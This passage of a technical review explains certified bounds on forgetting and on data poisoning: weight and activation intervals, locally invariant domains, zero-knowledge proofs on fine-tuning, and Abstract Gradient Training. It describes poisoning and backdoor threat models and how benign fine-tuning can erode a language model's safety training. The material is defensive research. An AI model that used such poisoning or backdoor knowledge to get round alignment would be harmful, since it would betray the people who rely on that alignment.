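Some of the same researchers have since applied intervals to activations instead of weights. In *InTAct*, Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025) argue that weight intervals produce bounds that widen with depth, and that restricting the weights preserves a network's behaviour only indirectly. InTAct records the range of each activation on earlier tasks, excluding the most extreme values, and penalises changes in a layer's output for activations within those ranges.

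Suppose a unit has two inputs, each between 0.9 and 1.1 on the old tasks. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.02, which InTAct would hardly penalise. A weight box that allowed both changes would also allow both weights to rise by 0.1, which can change the output by 0.22. InTAct can therefore permit large weight changes whose effects cancel out, and its bound for a single linear layer is exact.

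The tests used an image model far bigger than any InterContiNet could handle, with its pretrained core frozen. Across four domain-incremental benchmarks, adding InTAct to the best existing method raised average accuracy from 71.3% to 71.9%, and adding it to three weaker methods raised it by 4 to 13 percentage points.

In exchange, InTAct gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the change in individual layers of the classifier if the penalty becomes small enough, but it doesn't certify the accuracy of the whole model. The bound is tightest when old images still produce activations inside the recorded ranges. After the last task on one benchmark, 96% to 97% of the activation values were inside those ranges, but each image has hundreds of values, so almost every image probably had some outside.

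Other work bounds forgetting without intervals. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) studies artificial tasks made of clusters of points, and proves that, under certain conditions, forgetting almost disappears with high probability as the number of input dimensions grows. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds the expected forgetting under SGD, and finds that the bound is lower when the gradients of earlier and later tasks point in similar directions. These results help explain when ordinary training forgets little, but they can't certify that a particular network will still recognise a particular image after its next update.

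## Can an update be declared safe before it is made?

InterContiNet fits its weight intervals during its own training procedure, so its guarantee covers only models trained that way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead take a finished model and compute a box of weights in which every model meets a requirement. The owner can then update the model by any method, on any data, as long as the new weights stay in the box. Medical devices are one possible use, since US guidelines let manufacturers plan updates if they can show beforehand that the updates will be safe.

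### Locally invariant domains

Let φ(θ, x, y) be the score of a model with weights θ on an input x with label y, where lower is better. If the requirement concerns accuracy, φ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region T that contains the current weights and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the data distribution ≤ c, for every θ′ in T

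where c is the highest average error that the owner will accept.

The owner enforces this by *projection*, which replaces any weights outside T with the nearest point in T. If T is a box, projection moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearer end, as with the neuron whose proposed weight of 1.7 became 1.5. The guarantee then holds even if an attacker chose the new data, because it doesn't depend on where the proposed weights came from.

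It covers only the old requirement, however, and the current model must already meet that requirement, or no LID exists.

With several tasks, the owner computes a box for each and keeps the weights in their intersection. This intersection always contains the current weights, but it may be too small to include weights that work for the next task. In the earlier example with one weight and three tasks, the weight would stop at 0.8, but the third task needs at least 0.9.

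### Searching for the largest box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest possible LID. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so their experiments use boxes:

maximise the size of the box, subject to: IBP's upper bound on the average score ≤ c

IBP is sound, so every box that passes is safe on the examples used, although it may be smaller than the largest safe box.

A neuron y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights equal to 1 outputs 4 on the input (1, 3). Suppose the output must stay within 0.6 of 4. If the weights can move by up to r₁ and r₂ in either direction, the output can move by up to r₁ + 3r₂, so this sum can be at most 0.6. The box of allowed weights with the largest area has r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.1.

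A real network has too many weights to solve this by hand. The method instead uses a *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ:

L(r, λ) = size of the box + λ(c − IBP bound)

It then alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ × (IBP bound − c))

r ← r + η₂ × (slope of L with respect to r)

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. (The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs, which suit the equivalent problem of minimising −L.) If the box breaks the limit, the price rises until the box shrinks. If there is room to spare, the price falls and the box grows. For the neuron, measuring size by log r₁ + log r₂, the two sides balance at λ = 10/3, which gives the radii above.

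Accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes, so it has no useful slope, and the search instead uses *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the model gives to the correct class. The search can finish slightly over the limit, so a final check recomputes the bound with ordinary accuracy. Soundness depends only on this check, so shortcuts in the search don't affect it.

### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

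Suppose the neuron's next task requires w₂ to fall to 0.8. Within the largest box, it can fall only to 0.9. If w₁ stays fixed, w₂ can move by 0.2 and reach 0.8, although the resulting box has no area.

The same thing happens in real networks. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task appeared early. Later growth went mostly to weights that barely affect the output, while the weights the next task needed got very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop early and save boxes along the way, each with its own certificate. During the next task, they project the weights onto the nearest saved box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

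They also try freezing some weights before the search, using standard estimates of how much each weight matters to a task. They freeze the weights that matter most to the old task when they have no data from the next one. A small sample of data from the next task, called *look-ahead* data, lets them reserve the available movement for the weights that matter to that task. The table shows accuracy on the second task of class-incremental Split MNIST, averaged over 15 runs. Ranges cover two ways of estimating importance.

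| How the weights to freeze were chosen | Share frozen | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|
| None frozen | 0% | 20% |
| Old task's data | 5% | 39% |
| Old task's data | 50% | 14% |
| Look-ahead data | 50% | 35–37% |
| Look-ahead data | 82.5% | 73% |
| Look-ahead data | 95% | 5–7% |

Look-ahead data clearly helped, but 73% is probably optimistic because the team picked the best of seven freezing rates using the same runs. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 percentage points at the best rate.

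With stored data from old tasks, the owner can also compute a new box around the *current* weights. Once w₂ has fallen to 0.9, the neuron's output is 3.7, still 0.3 above the minimum. The largest symmetrical box around this point lets w₂ fall to 0.85, and repeating the process brings w₂ as close to 0.8 as we like.

### From test examples to new data

The definition of a LID refers to the whole data distribution, but the final check uses a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction. For scores between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a permitted failure probability of β, the certified error on the sample must be at most

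c − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039, so the box needs a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy on new data. The replay version draws only 200 examples per task when it recomputes a box, which raises the correction to 0.087.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state this bound for a single updated model. That isn't enough if the update may depend on the test examples, and a LID is supposed to allow any update. A large box might contain a model that gets all 1,000 examples right and does badly on everything else.

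We can easily close this gap by scoring each example 1 if IBP proves that *every* model in the box classifies it correctly, and 0 otherwise. If the box was fixed before the examples were drawn, these scores are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. On new data, every model in the box is at least as accurate as the average score, so a single correction of 0.039 covers all of them, including any that a later update produces by training on the test examples.

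This requires examples that were not used to train the model or fit the box. The paper says that the evaluation set must be held out, but its printed algorithm trains the model and computes the box on the same data. The resulting certificate is valid for those examples, but accuracy on new ones could be lower.

Saving several boxes adds another complication, because one of them may pass by luck. If m boxes are tested on the same examples, replacing β with β/m makes all the certificates hold together with the original confidence. At the published settings, one search saves between 10 and 100 boxes:

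| Experiment | Boxes saved per search | Correction with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| A single box | 1 | 0.039 |
| Split MNIST | about 10 | 0.051 |
| Language classifiers | about 35 | 0.057 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | about 100 | 0.062 |

The language experiments need a further adjustment because they use *macro-accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each class. This gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, even though it has fewer examples. If 100 of the 1,000 examples were hateful and 900 were not, the correction for a single box would be about 0.065.

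None of this is necessary if the owner can list every case that matters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for software agents that move around small grids. It lists every square where some move could be unsafe, such as stepping into a hole in a frozen lake, then computes a box of weights in which the agent's preferred move is safe on all of them. The search uses the total probability of the safe moves. If two moves are safe and their probabilities total more than 2/3, at least one must exceed 1/3, while the unsafe moves share less than 1/3, so the most probable move is safe.

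They then trained the agents on a lake with the holes in different places. All the methods learned the new lake perfectly, but they differed on the old one:

| Method | Dangerous squares where the agent still moves safely | Safe journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The certificate covers avoiding holes but not reaching the goal, and one of the ten SafeAdapt agents no longer reached the goal on the old lake. The certificate also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred move. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a finite list of states and that IBP may allow little change to larger networks.

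### Results on images

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested LIDs on Split MNIST with a small network that had two convolutional layers, averaging the results over 100 runs with different pairs of digits. In the task-incremental setting, every method designed to prevent forgetting worked well. In the two harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but LIDs stayed competitive with EWC and LwF. The paper shows the certified accuracies only in charts. They are lower than the measured accuracies, as expected for a worst case, but high enough to be informative.

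InterContiNet's boxes often shrank until they left almost no room for learning. It stops at the first box that passes, whereas the LID search keeps looking for a larger one. InterContiNet was also slower, taking 70 seconds to train on two tasks (52 of them on the box), compared with 43 seconds with a LID (13 on the box) and 16 seconds with plain SGD.

Replay improved the results in the harder settings. With the largest store, LIDs beat A-GEM, an established replay method, in the class-incremental setting. But that store held 15,000 images, a quarter of the MNIST training set, and many owners would be unable or unwilling to keep that much data.

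For Split CIFAR-10, the team trained a whole ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the first task and then updated only the last layer. This avoids IBP's main weakness, because the last layer's inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights, so IBP is exact for each image. In the domain-incremental setting, LIDs were more accurate than the other methods, although their certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved. The class-incremental setting remained very difficult for every method.

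### Classifiers built on language models

The other experiments used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The embeddings came from models by OpenAI, Alibaba, Voyage AI and others, and stayed fixed. The team trained a single linear layer on top of them to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They computed LIDs for that layer, then updated it on five other hate-speech datasets.

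Certified macro-accuracy on Jigsaw remained non-trivial for every combination of embedding and dataset. The restriction sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset. A similar test updated an English sentiment classifier on other languages. It also gave non-trivial certificates, and accuracy on the new languages was close to that of EWC.

Some of the updated classifiers beat the baseline, but we can learn little about the boxes from this. The hate-speech charts compare all the embeddings with one baseline built on M2-BERT, and the sentiment charts use one built on Voyage-3, so a classifier could beat its baseline just because its embeddings were better.

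Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call these results the first empirical evidence that guarantees against forgetting or loss of alignment are possible in real systems based on language models. This claim is reasonable for a system in which only a classifier changes. A company could use a LID to update a hate-speech filter without losing its accuracy on older kinds of abuse. But the language model never changed, and the requirement applied to labels for existing text, not to text a model writes.

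### Could a box preserve a whole model's alignment?

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a language model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, film reviews or code made attacks on them more successful. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a model can pass all standard black-box tests and still become severely misaligned after one benign update. A sound weight box could exclude such an update if the requirement covers the affected behaviour.

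Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data damages alignment. They argue that alignment depends on a small set of sensitive directions in weight space. Fine-tuning may start at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the loss bends its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They conclude that defences that only steer the initial updates away from the sensitive directions will fail.

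That objection doesn't apply to a LID, which restricts where the weights can end up, whatever path they take. But a sensitive direction that involves many weights at once would make the box very small. Suppose a model stays safe only while the changes to a million weights add up to between −1 and 1. A box with equal intervals can then let each weight move by at most 0.000001 in either direction. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) also suggests that the boxes will be small, because it finds that even quantization and random noise in the weights can weaken safety training.

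IBP would probably make the boxes smaller still. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle handle models of any size, but warn that in deep networks, uncertainty in the early layers widens the output bounds so much that those layers may be effectively frozen. The guarantee would then cover a large model, but only its last few layers could change.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a limit on average safety loss still allows serious failures on a substantial fraction of prompts. Even if every model in a box is guaranteed to refuse at least 95% of harmful test prompts, the box may contain a model that answers every prompt about one dangerous topic, as long as that topic makes up no more than 5% of the test. Requiring a refusal on every listed prompt, as SafeAdapt requires a safe move on every listed square, would prevent such failures on those prompts. However,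 the box would be smaller, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover prompts outside the list.

### Proofs about the size or form of an update

A regulator may want to check an update without seeing the model's weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company that fine-tuned the model proves that the difference between the old and new weights obeys one of three limits:

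- *Norm*: the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- *Rank*: each matrix of changes is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. LoRA, a popular method of cheap fine-tuning, produces changes like this.
- *Sparsity*: at most k weights have changed.

In a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the complete proof was 1.7 megabytes. Creating it took about six minutes, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography.

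Shang and colleagues state that these proofs limit how the weights change, not how the model behaves. In the earlier two-layer example, replacing the output weights (1, −1) with (−1, 1) reverses the output from −1 to 1. The update changes only two weights and has rank 1, so it would pass the GPT-2 test's rank limit of 8 and sparsity limit of 200.

The norm test also looks weaker than reported. It adds up the weight changes with random signs, repeats this 40 times, and rejects the update if any sum is larger than a threshold, which is about 4.4ε by the paper's formula. If an update has a norm of 1.5ε spread evenly over many weights, the test should catch it only about 13% of the time, but the paper reports 99.6%. The soundness proof appears to make a related error by treating an upper bound on the probability of a large sum as a lower bound.

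A sound norm proof could be combined with a LID. If the norm of the changes is at most ε, no single weight has moved by more than ε, so the update lies inside any certified box that extends at least ε from the original weights in every direction. The regulator could confirm this without seeing the new weights. In the GPT-2 test, though, ε was 3 for each feedforward matrix, so the box would have to allow any one weight in those matrices to move by 3.

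## How can training on altered data be bounded?

Keeping updates inside a safe box doesn't help if someone altered the original training data. The owner then needs to know which weights that training could have produced. To find them, we carry a weight box through every training step, as we did in the first section for one step of a single neuron.

*Data poisoning* means altering, adding or removing training data to change the trained model. It is a practical threat because many models learn from data that strangers can edit or submit. Sosnin and colleagues cite a 2017 demonstration that poisoning could easily manipulate recommendations on YouTube, eBay and Yelp, and a 2019 demonstration in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make a model misclassify chosen examples. Most defences look for known kinds of attack and may miss new ones, whereas a certificate covers every attack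 within a stated limit.

### What the attacker wants

Poisoning attacks usually have one of three goals. In each case, we can measure the attacker's success with a number J, and the certificate has to give an upper bound on J.

- An *untargeted* attack tries to make the whole model useless. J is the average loss over a set of examples.
- A *targeted* attack tries to change the predictions for particular inputs and leave the rest alone. J is the fraction of those inputs whose prediction falls outside a *safe set*.
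- A *backdoor* attack trains the model to misbehave only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a traffic cone in front of a lane-detection system. J is the fraction of inputs for which some allowed trigger pushes the prediction outside the safe set.

If the safe set contains only the correct label, the certified accuracy is 1 minus the upper bound on J. The set can also include harmless wrong labels. For example, a driving system can safely mistake a lane marking for a person, though the reverse is unsafe.

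Backdoor attacks change both the training data and the test input, so a certificate against them must bound the outputs while both the weights and the input vary.

### What the attacker may change

The threat model limits the attacker's changes to the data. Sosnin and colleagues consider three:

| Threat model | Allowed changes | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded changes | Alter up to n examples, moving the features by at most ε and the labels by at most ν | Someone adds a faint pattern to some images |
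| Removal | Delete up to n examples | Users withdraw their data |
| Substitution | Replace up to n examples with anything at all | Fake accounts submit invented data |

The limits ε and ν can use different measures of distance. If ε limits the largest change to any single feature, the allowed inputs form a box. If it limits the straight-line distance, the interval method encloses the allowed inputs in a larger box, so the bounds are still sound but looser.

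The attacker also knows everything about the run, including the starting weights, the training data and its order. This assumption is pessimistic, but a certificate that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

### From datasets to weights

Finding the worst allowed dataset is hard even for simple models. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that measuring a dataset's robustness is NP-complete for linear classifiers, even if the attacker can change only the labels. Exact methods exist, such as the one in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), but bounding the reachable weights avoids the search over datasets.

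Let M(D) be the weights that training returns for a dataset D, and let Θ be a box that contains M(D̃) for every allowed dataset D̃. Then

max over allowed datasets D̃ of J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ)

This holds because Θ contains the weights that training on the worst allowed dataset returns.

The right-hand side no longer involves datasets, so the methods for bounding a network's outputs over a weight box apply directly. For a targeted attack on one input, we can rule out every class whose highest possible logit is below another class's lowest. If all the remaining classes are in the safe set, no allowed attack succeeds on that input.

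### Abstract Gradient Training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT) computes the box Θ alongside the ordinary training run:

1. Start with a box of zero width at the initial weights.
2. For each example in the batch, bound its gradient over every weight vector in the current box. Under bounded changes, compute a second, wider interval that also covers every allowed change to the example.
3. Combine these intervals into lower and upper bounds on the batch's average gradient, assuming that the attacker makes the n most damaging changes. Do this separately for each weight.
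4. Update both ends of each weight's interval:

new lower end = old lower end − α × (highest average gradient)

new upper end = old upper end − α × (lowest average gradient)

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every batch.

The ends cross over in step 4 because gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the highest gradient gives the lowest new weight.

We can prove by induction that the final box contains all the reachable weights. The first box contains the only possible starting point. If the box before a step contains all the weights reachable at that point, the average gradient for any of them lies between the gradient bounds, so the box after the step contains all the new weights.

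Of the two gradient intervals in step 2, the narrower one reflects only the uncertainty left by earlier batches, and the wider one also includes what the attacker could do to the current example. Whether changes to features or labels have more effect depends on the task. In regression, a change to the features affects both the forward and backward passes, while a change to the label enters only at the start of the backward pass. In classification, flipping a label changes it from 0 to 1 or back, which is a much bigger change than a small ε.

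### Combining the gradients

For a batch of b examples and a single weight, let example i's gradient lie in [gᵢ⁻, gᵢ⁺] if the attacker leaves the example alone and in [hᵢ⁻, hᵢ⁺] if the attacker may alter it. Sosnin and colleagues use a different rule for each threat model.

*Bounded changes.* Altering example i can raise the upper bound on the sum by hᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁺, so the rule picks the n examples for which this difference is largest:

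highest average = (sum of all gᵢ⁺ + sum of the n largest hᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁺) / b

lowest average = (sum of all gᵢ⁻ + sum of the n smallest hᵢ⁻ − gᵢ⁻) / b

*Removal.* Deleting the examples with the lowest gradients raises the average most, and deleting those with the highest lowers it most:

highest average = (sum of the b − n largest gᵢ⁺) / (b − n)

lowest average = (sum of the b − n smallest gᵢ⁻) / (b − n)

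*Substitution.* The attacker deletes n examples in the same way, then adds n new ones whose gradients can be anything from −κ to κ:

highest average = (sum of the b − n largest gᵢ⁺ + nκ) / b

lowest average = (sum of the b − n smallest gᵢ⁻ − nκ) / b

For example, suppose the four gradients in a batch are −3, −1, 0 and 2, with no uncertainty from earlier steps. Their average is −0.5. If the attacker can affect one example, the bounds are as follows:

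| Threat model | Extra assumption | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded changes | The most sensitive gradient can move by 1 either way | [−0.75, −0.25] |
| Removal | None | [−1.33, 0.33] |
| Substitution | κ = 4 | [−2, 1.25] |

(The 2025 paper describes the sorting as "by magnitude". If that meant absolute values, removal would drop the 0 and give an upper bound of −0.67, which is below the average of the unaltered batch. The rule only works with ordinary order, in which −3 is the smallest number.)

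All three rules choose the worst examples separately for each weight, although an attacker has to choose the same examples for all of them. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradients of four examples are (−3, 0), (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Deleting the first example changes the average gradient to (0, −1), and deleting the second changes it to (−1, 0). The removal rule bounds the average above by 0 for each weight, so its box includes (0, 0), which no single deletion can produce. With thousands of weights, each weight may have a different set of worst examples.

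### Why substitution needs clipping

A substituted example can have any gradient. For the neuron y = wx with squared error, a substituted example with x = 1 and a target of −1,000,000 has a gradient of about 2,000,000. A more extreme target would give a larger gradient, so no finite interval can contain every possible update.

AGT therefore requires the training procedure to *clip* each example's gradient, so that any component above κ becomes κ and any below −κ becomes −κ. The n new examples can then change each component of the sum by at most nκ in either direction, whatever they contain. The resulting box is valid only for a model trained with the same clipping. AGT doesn't need clipping to handle bounded changes or removal, so it can certify ordinary training against them.

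Clipping is already common in differentially private training, which limits the influence of each person's data. The usual version scales down the whole gradient if it exceeds a maximum length. AGT clips each component separately because this is easier to combine with intervals.

A lower κ weakens the attacker but also slows learning. If κ is 1 instead of 4, the gradients in the earlier batch become −1, −1, 0 and 1. The bounds for substitution narrow from [−2, 1.25] to [−0.75, 0.25], but the average gradient of the unaltered batch shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25.

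Clipping also gives a simple standard for judging the final box. With clipping, no dataset can move a weight by more than ακ in one step, so after T steps every weight is within ακT of where it started, even if the attacker replaced all the data. If the computed box is nearly as wide as this range, it gives the owner almost no information about the effect of changing n examples.

### A model with one weight

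The model f(x, θ) = θx has a single weight, which starts at θ = 0. It trains on a single batch of four identical examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is the squared error (θx − y)², so each example's slope is 2(θ − 1). At each step, the attacker may move one label by up to 0.5.

In the first step, the three unaltered examples each have a slope of −2, and the altered one has a slope between −3 and −1. The average slope lies in [−2.25, −1.75], so the exact interval for the new weight is [0.175, 0.225].

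In the second step, the weight is already uncertain:

- Slope of an unaltered example: [2(0.175 − 1), 2(0.225 − 1)] = [−1.65, −1.55]
- Slope of an altered example: [−2.65, −0.55]
- Average slope: [(4 × −1.65 − 1)/4, (4 × −1.55 + 1)/4] = [−1.9, −1.3]
- New weight: [0.175 + 0.13, 0.225 + 0.19] = [0.305, 0.415]

The true range is [0.315, 0.405]. To see why, write out the whole update:

new θ = θ − 0.2(θ − 1) ± 0.025 = 0.8θ + 0.2 ± 0.025

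The first form uses θ twice, which causes the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic computes the lower end from a weight of 0.175 and the gradient for a weight of 0.225, but no training run can have both weights at once. The second form uses θ once and gives the exact range.

Over a whole training run, the dependency problem feeds on itself. If w is the width of the interval before a step, then

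computed width after the step = 1.2w + 0.05

true width after the step = 0.8w + 0.05

Real gradient descent pulls different starting points together, because a weight that is farther below 1 gets a bigger push upwards. The computed interval grows instead:

| Steps | Computed interval | Computed width | True interval | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.175, 0.225] | 0.05 | [0.175, 0.225] | 0.05 |
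| 2 | [0.305, 0.415] | 0.11 | [0.315, 0.405] | 0.09 |
| 5 | [0.49, 0.86] | 0.37 | [0.59, 0.76] | 0.17 |
| 10 | [0.24, 1.54] | 1.30 | [0.78, 1.00] | 0.22 |
| 20 | [−3.68, 5.66] | 9.33 | [0.86, 1.11] | 0.25 |

After 20 steps, the attacker can raise the loss on an unaltered example to at most about 0.02. The certified upper bound is sound, but it is about 22. The loss before training was 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that training reduced the loss.

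We fixed this here by rearranging the update, but that usually doesn't work for a neural network. Each weight's gradient depends on all the other weights through products and ReLUs, so we can't collect θ into one term.

Larger batches tighten the bound. With 4,000 examples in the batch instead of four, the attacker's one label would add 0.00005 to the width at each step instead of 0.05, and the computed width after 20 steps would be about 0.009. But the width would still grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, so a long enough run would make the bound useless. Sosnin and colleagues report the same pattern in real networks, where informative certificates often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

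### What the certificate assumes

AGT's certificate applies to one particular training run. It assumes that the attacker's changes to the data would not have affected the starting weights, the order of the data or the *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate and number of steps.

The owner can easily fix the starting weights by recording the random seed. The owner could instead cover a range of starting weights by beginning with a box of non-zero width, but this box would grow too. In the one-weight model, a starting interval of width 0.1 adds about 3.8 to the computed width after 20 steps, while the true range widens by only about 0.001.

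Fixing the order means each example keeps its place in its batch. If the attacker deletes an example, its batch shrinks and later examples don't move up to fill the gap. The certificate doesn't cover deleting the example and reshuffling the rest, which gives a different training run. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bound could allow for any order by taking the most extreme gradients from the whole dataset instead of from each batch, but the bound would then be looser.

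The assumption about hyperparameters is easy to break by accident. Many developers choose the learning rate or the stopping point by checking accuracy on some of their data. An attacker who could have altered those data could also have influenced the choice. The same applies to anything else the developer calculates from the training data, such as the averages used to rescale the inputs.

AGT also allows the attacker to alter n examples in every batch, and to alter the same example differently each time training returns to it. This makes the box larger than necessary for a fixed poisoned dataset. Because the limit applies to each batch, with ten batches and n = 50 the certificate covers 500 altered examples if they are spread evenly, but only 50 if they could be anywhere, since they might all fall in the same batch.

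If the attacker can't control the order, the owner can make a stronger claim that holds with high probability. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned and the owner shuffles it into 200 batches of 10,000. Each batch contains about 100 poisoned examples on average, and the chance that any batch contains more than 150 is below 0.5%. A certificate for n = 150 would therefore almost certainly cover the attack.

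Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT also works for other gradient-based optimisers, such as Adam, but they give the rules only for SGD.

### FullCert

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) also carries a weight box through training, but its attacker can alter every training input at once, by up to ε in each feature, and then the test input by up to ε′. The labels stay fixed. AGT covers the same changes to the training data if n equals the batch size and ν is zero. Because FullCert doesn't limit the number of altered examples, a larger batch can't dilute the attack.

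Lorenz and colleagues explain why the computed box never gets narrower. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so

new radius = old radius + α × (radius of the average gradient)

They also analyse a simplified problem with a single best set of weights. The box moves reliably towards this optimum until it contains the optimum. The gradient could then point either way, and the bounds start to diverge.

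The one-weight model behaves similarly. If the attacker lowers one label by 0.5, the best weight is 0.875. The upper end of the computed interval passes this value at step 6, and the lower end, which had been rising, starts to fall at step 7. By step 12, the interval includes negative weights. Stopping at step 6 would give the highest certified lower bound, about 0.49.

From their analysis, Lorenz and colleagues recommend few training steps and a small learning rate, but these two recommendations can conflict. In the one-weight model, halving the learning rate increases the number of steps needed to get equally close to the optimum from 20 to about 42, and increases the computed width from 9.3 to about 13.

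The tests used two simple two-class problems: separating two interlocking half-circles of points (Two-Moons) and telling handwritten ones from sevens (MNIST 1/7). Starting from models with 50% accuracy, about what guessing would score, FullCert certified 75% accuracy on Two-Moons with ε = ε′ = 0.001 and 60% on MNIST 1/7 with ε = ε′ = 0.0001.

The team also trained some models on 100 trusted examples first. This raised the final certified accuracy, but the later training on possibly altered data added less when the starting model was better.

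The certificate covers only extremely small changes to the MNIST images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring shades of grey in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, which is 40 times the limit, so an attacker who edits ordinary image files couldn't make a change small enough for the certificate to cover. Lorenz and colleagues attribute these small limits to loose interval bounds, and suggest using tighter bounds or assuming that the attacker controls only some of the data.

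## How much poisoning can training bounds certify?

Unlike FullCert, AGT can limit the attacker to n examples in each batch. With this limit, Sosnin and colleagues obtained informative guarantees on three larger tasks:

| Task | Layers trained | Batch size | Passes over the data | What the attacker could alter | Seconds per step, ordinary training | Seconds per step, AGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
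| Household electricity use | All | 10,000 | 1 | Inputs and labels | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Retinal scans | Dense layer only | 6,000 | 2 | Inputs and labels of one new disease | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Steering angles | Dense layers only | 10,000 | 2 | Labels of one new video | 42 | 53 |

They say AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but each step on the scans took almost ten times as long.

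### Household electricity

This dataset has about two million examples with 11 features each, so one pass takes about 205 steps. The standard network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the team tracked upper and lower bounds on its test mean squared error throughout training. The bounds became looser when the attacker could alter more examples, or change their inputs or labels by more. Some bounds were still informative at n = 10,000, where the attacker can alter every example in every batch by a small amount.

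The team then varied the training settings against a fixed attack, which changed each input feature by at most 0.01 in 100 examples per batch and left the labels unchanged. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, while larger batches tightened them. A higher learning rate made the error fall faster, but the bounds loosened faster too.

### Retinal scans and steering

The retinal scans come from OCTMNIST, a set of small medical images with one normal class and three diseases. The network classified them as normal or abnormal, using two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. The team first trained it without the rarest disease, Drusen, using a method that makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes. They then trained only the dense layer on batches of 3,000 Drusen scans and 3,000 others. The threat model assumes that the Drusen scans may be poisoned and that the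 pre-training data is clean.

The pre-trained model's accuracy is a natural baseline, because the owner could keep that model and ignore the suspect data. If the attacker could only change labels, the certified accuracy fell to this baseline at about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of the Drusen scans. If the attacker could only change pixels, by up to 0.02 each, it fell below the baseline at about 500 scans. (An appendix gives the share of new data as 30% of each batch instead of half, in which case 600 scans would be a third of the new data.)

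The guarantees were weaker still against an attacker who could change both pixels and labels without limit. AGT needs gradient clipping in this case, and Sosnin and colleagues write that increasing the clipping limit κ raised the certified accuracy and lowered the ordinary accuracy. Under AGT's formula, a larger κ should have the opposite effect, because it gives each substituted example more influence. Sosnin and colleagues may have meant stronger clipping, which is a smaller κ.

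In the backdoor test, the attacker could also alter the test scans, by the same amount as the training scans. Pixel changes of 0.009 (about two shades of grey in an 8-bit image, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) brought the certified accuracy below 50% even when all the training data were clean. The test-time trigger alone caused this drop, so a tighter method for checking the final network could improve the result without any change to the training bounds.

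The steering experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The team pre-trained it on five videos and then trained its dense layers on a sixth, which had difficult lighting. They assumed that only the labels of this last video could be wrong. Training on it improved the predictions, but the certified error grew with the number of labels that could be wrong, and much faster when each label could be further off. One illustration allowed 300 labels in each batch, or 3%, to be wrong by up to 0.01.

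### Why these settings suit the bounds

All three tasks used very large batches, which dilute a fixed number of altered examples. Large batches also mean fewer steps per pass over the data, so the weight box has fewer steps in which to grow, even if the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data.

Training was also brief. The learning rate fell according to α/(1 + ηn), with η = 10 for steering, 5 for the scans and 0.2 for electricity. If n counts batches, the learning rate for the second steering step was one-eleventh of the initial rate. Over the whole run, the learning rates add up to about 1.2 times the initial rate for steering, 1.8 times for the scans and 19 times for electricity. The image certificates therefore cover a short adjustment to a model that the owner already trusts.

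The tasks also had a single output or two classes. With ten classes, cross-entropy gives an output slope, p − y, for each class. These slopes always add up to zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, and the gradient at each hidden unit combines all ten.

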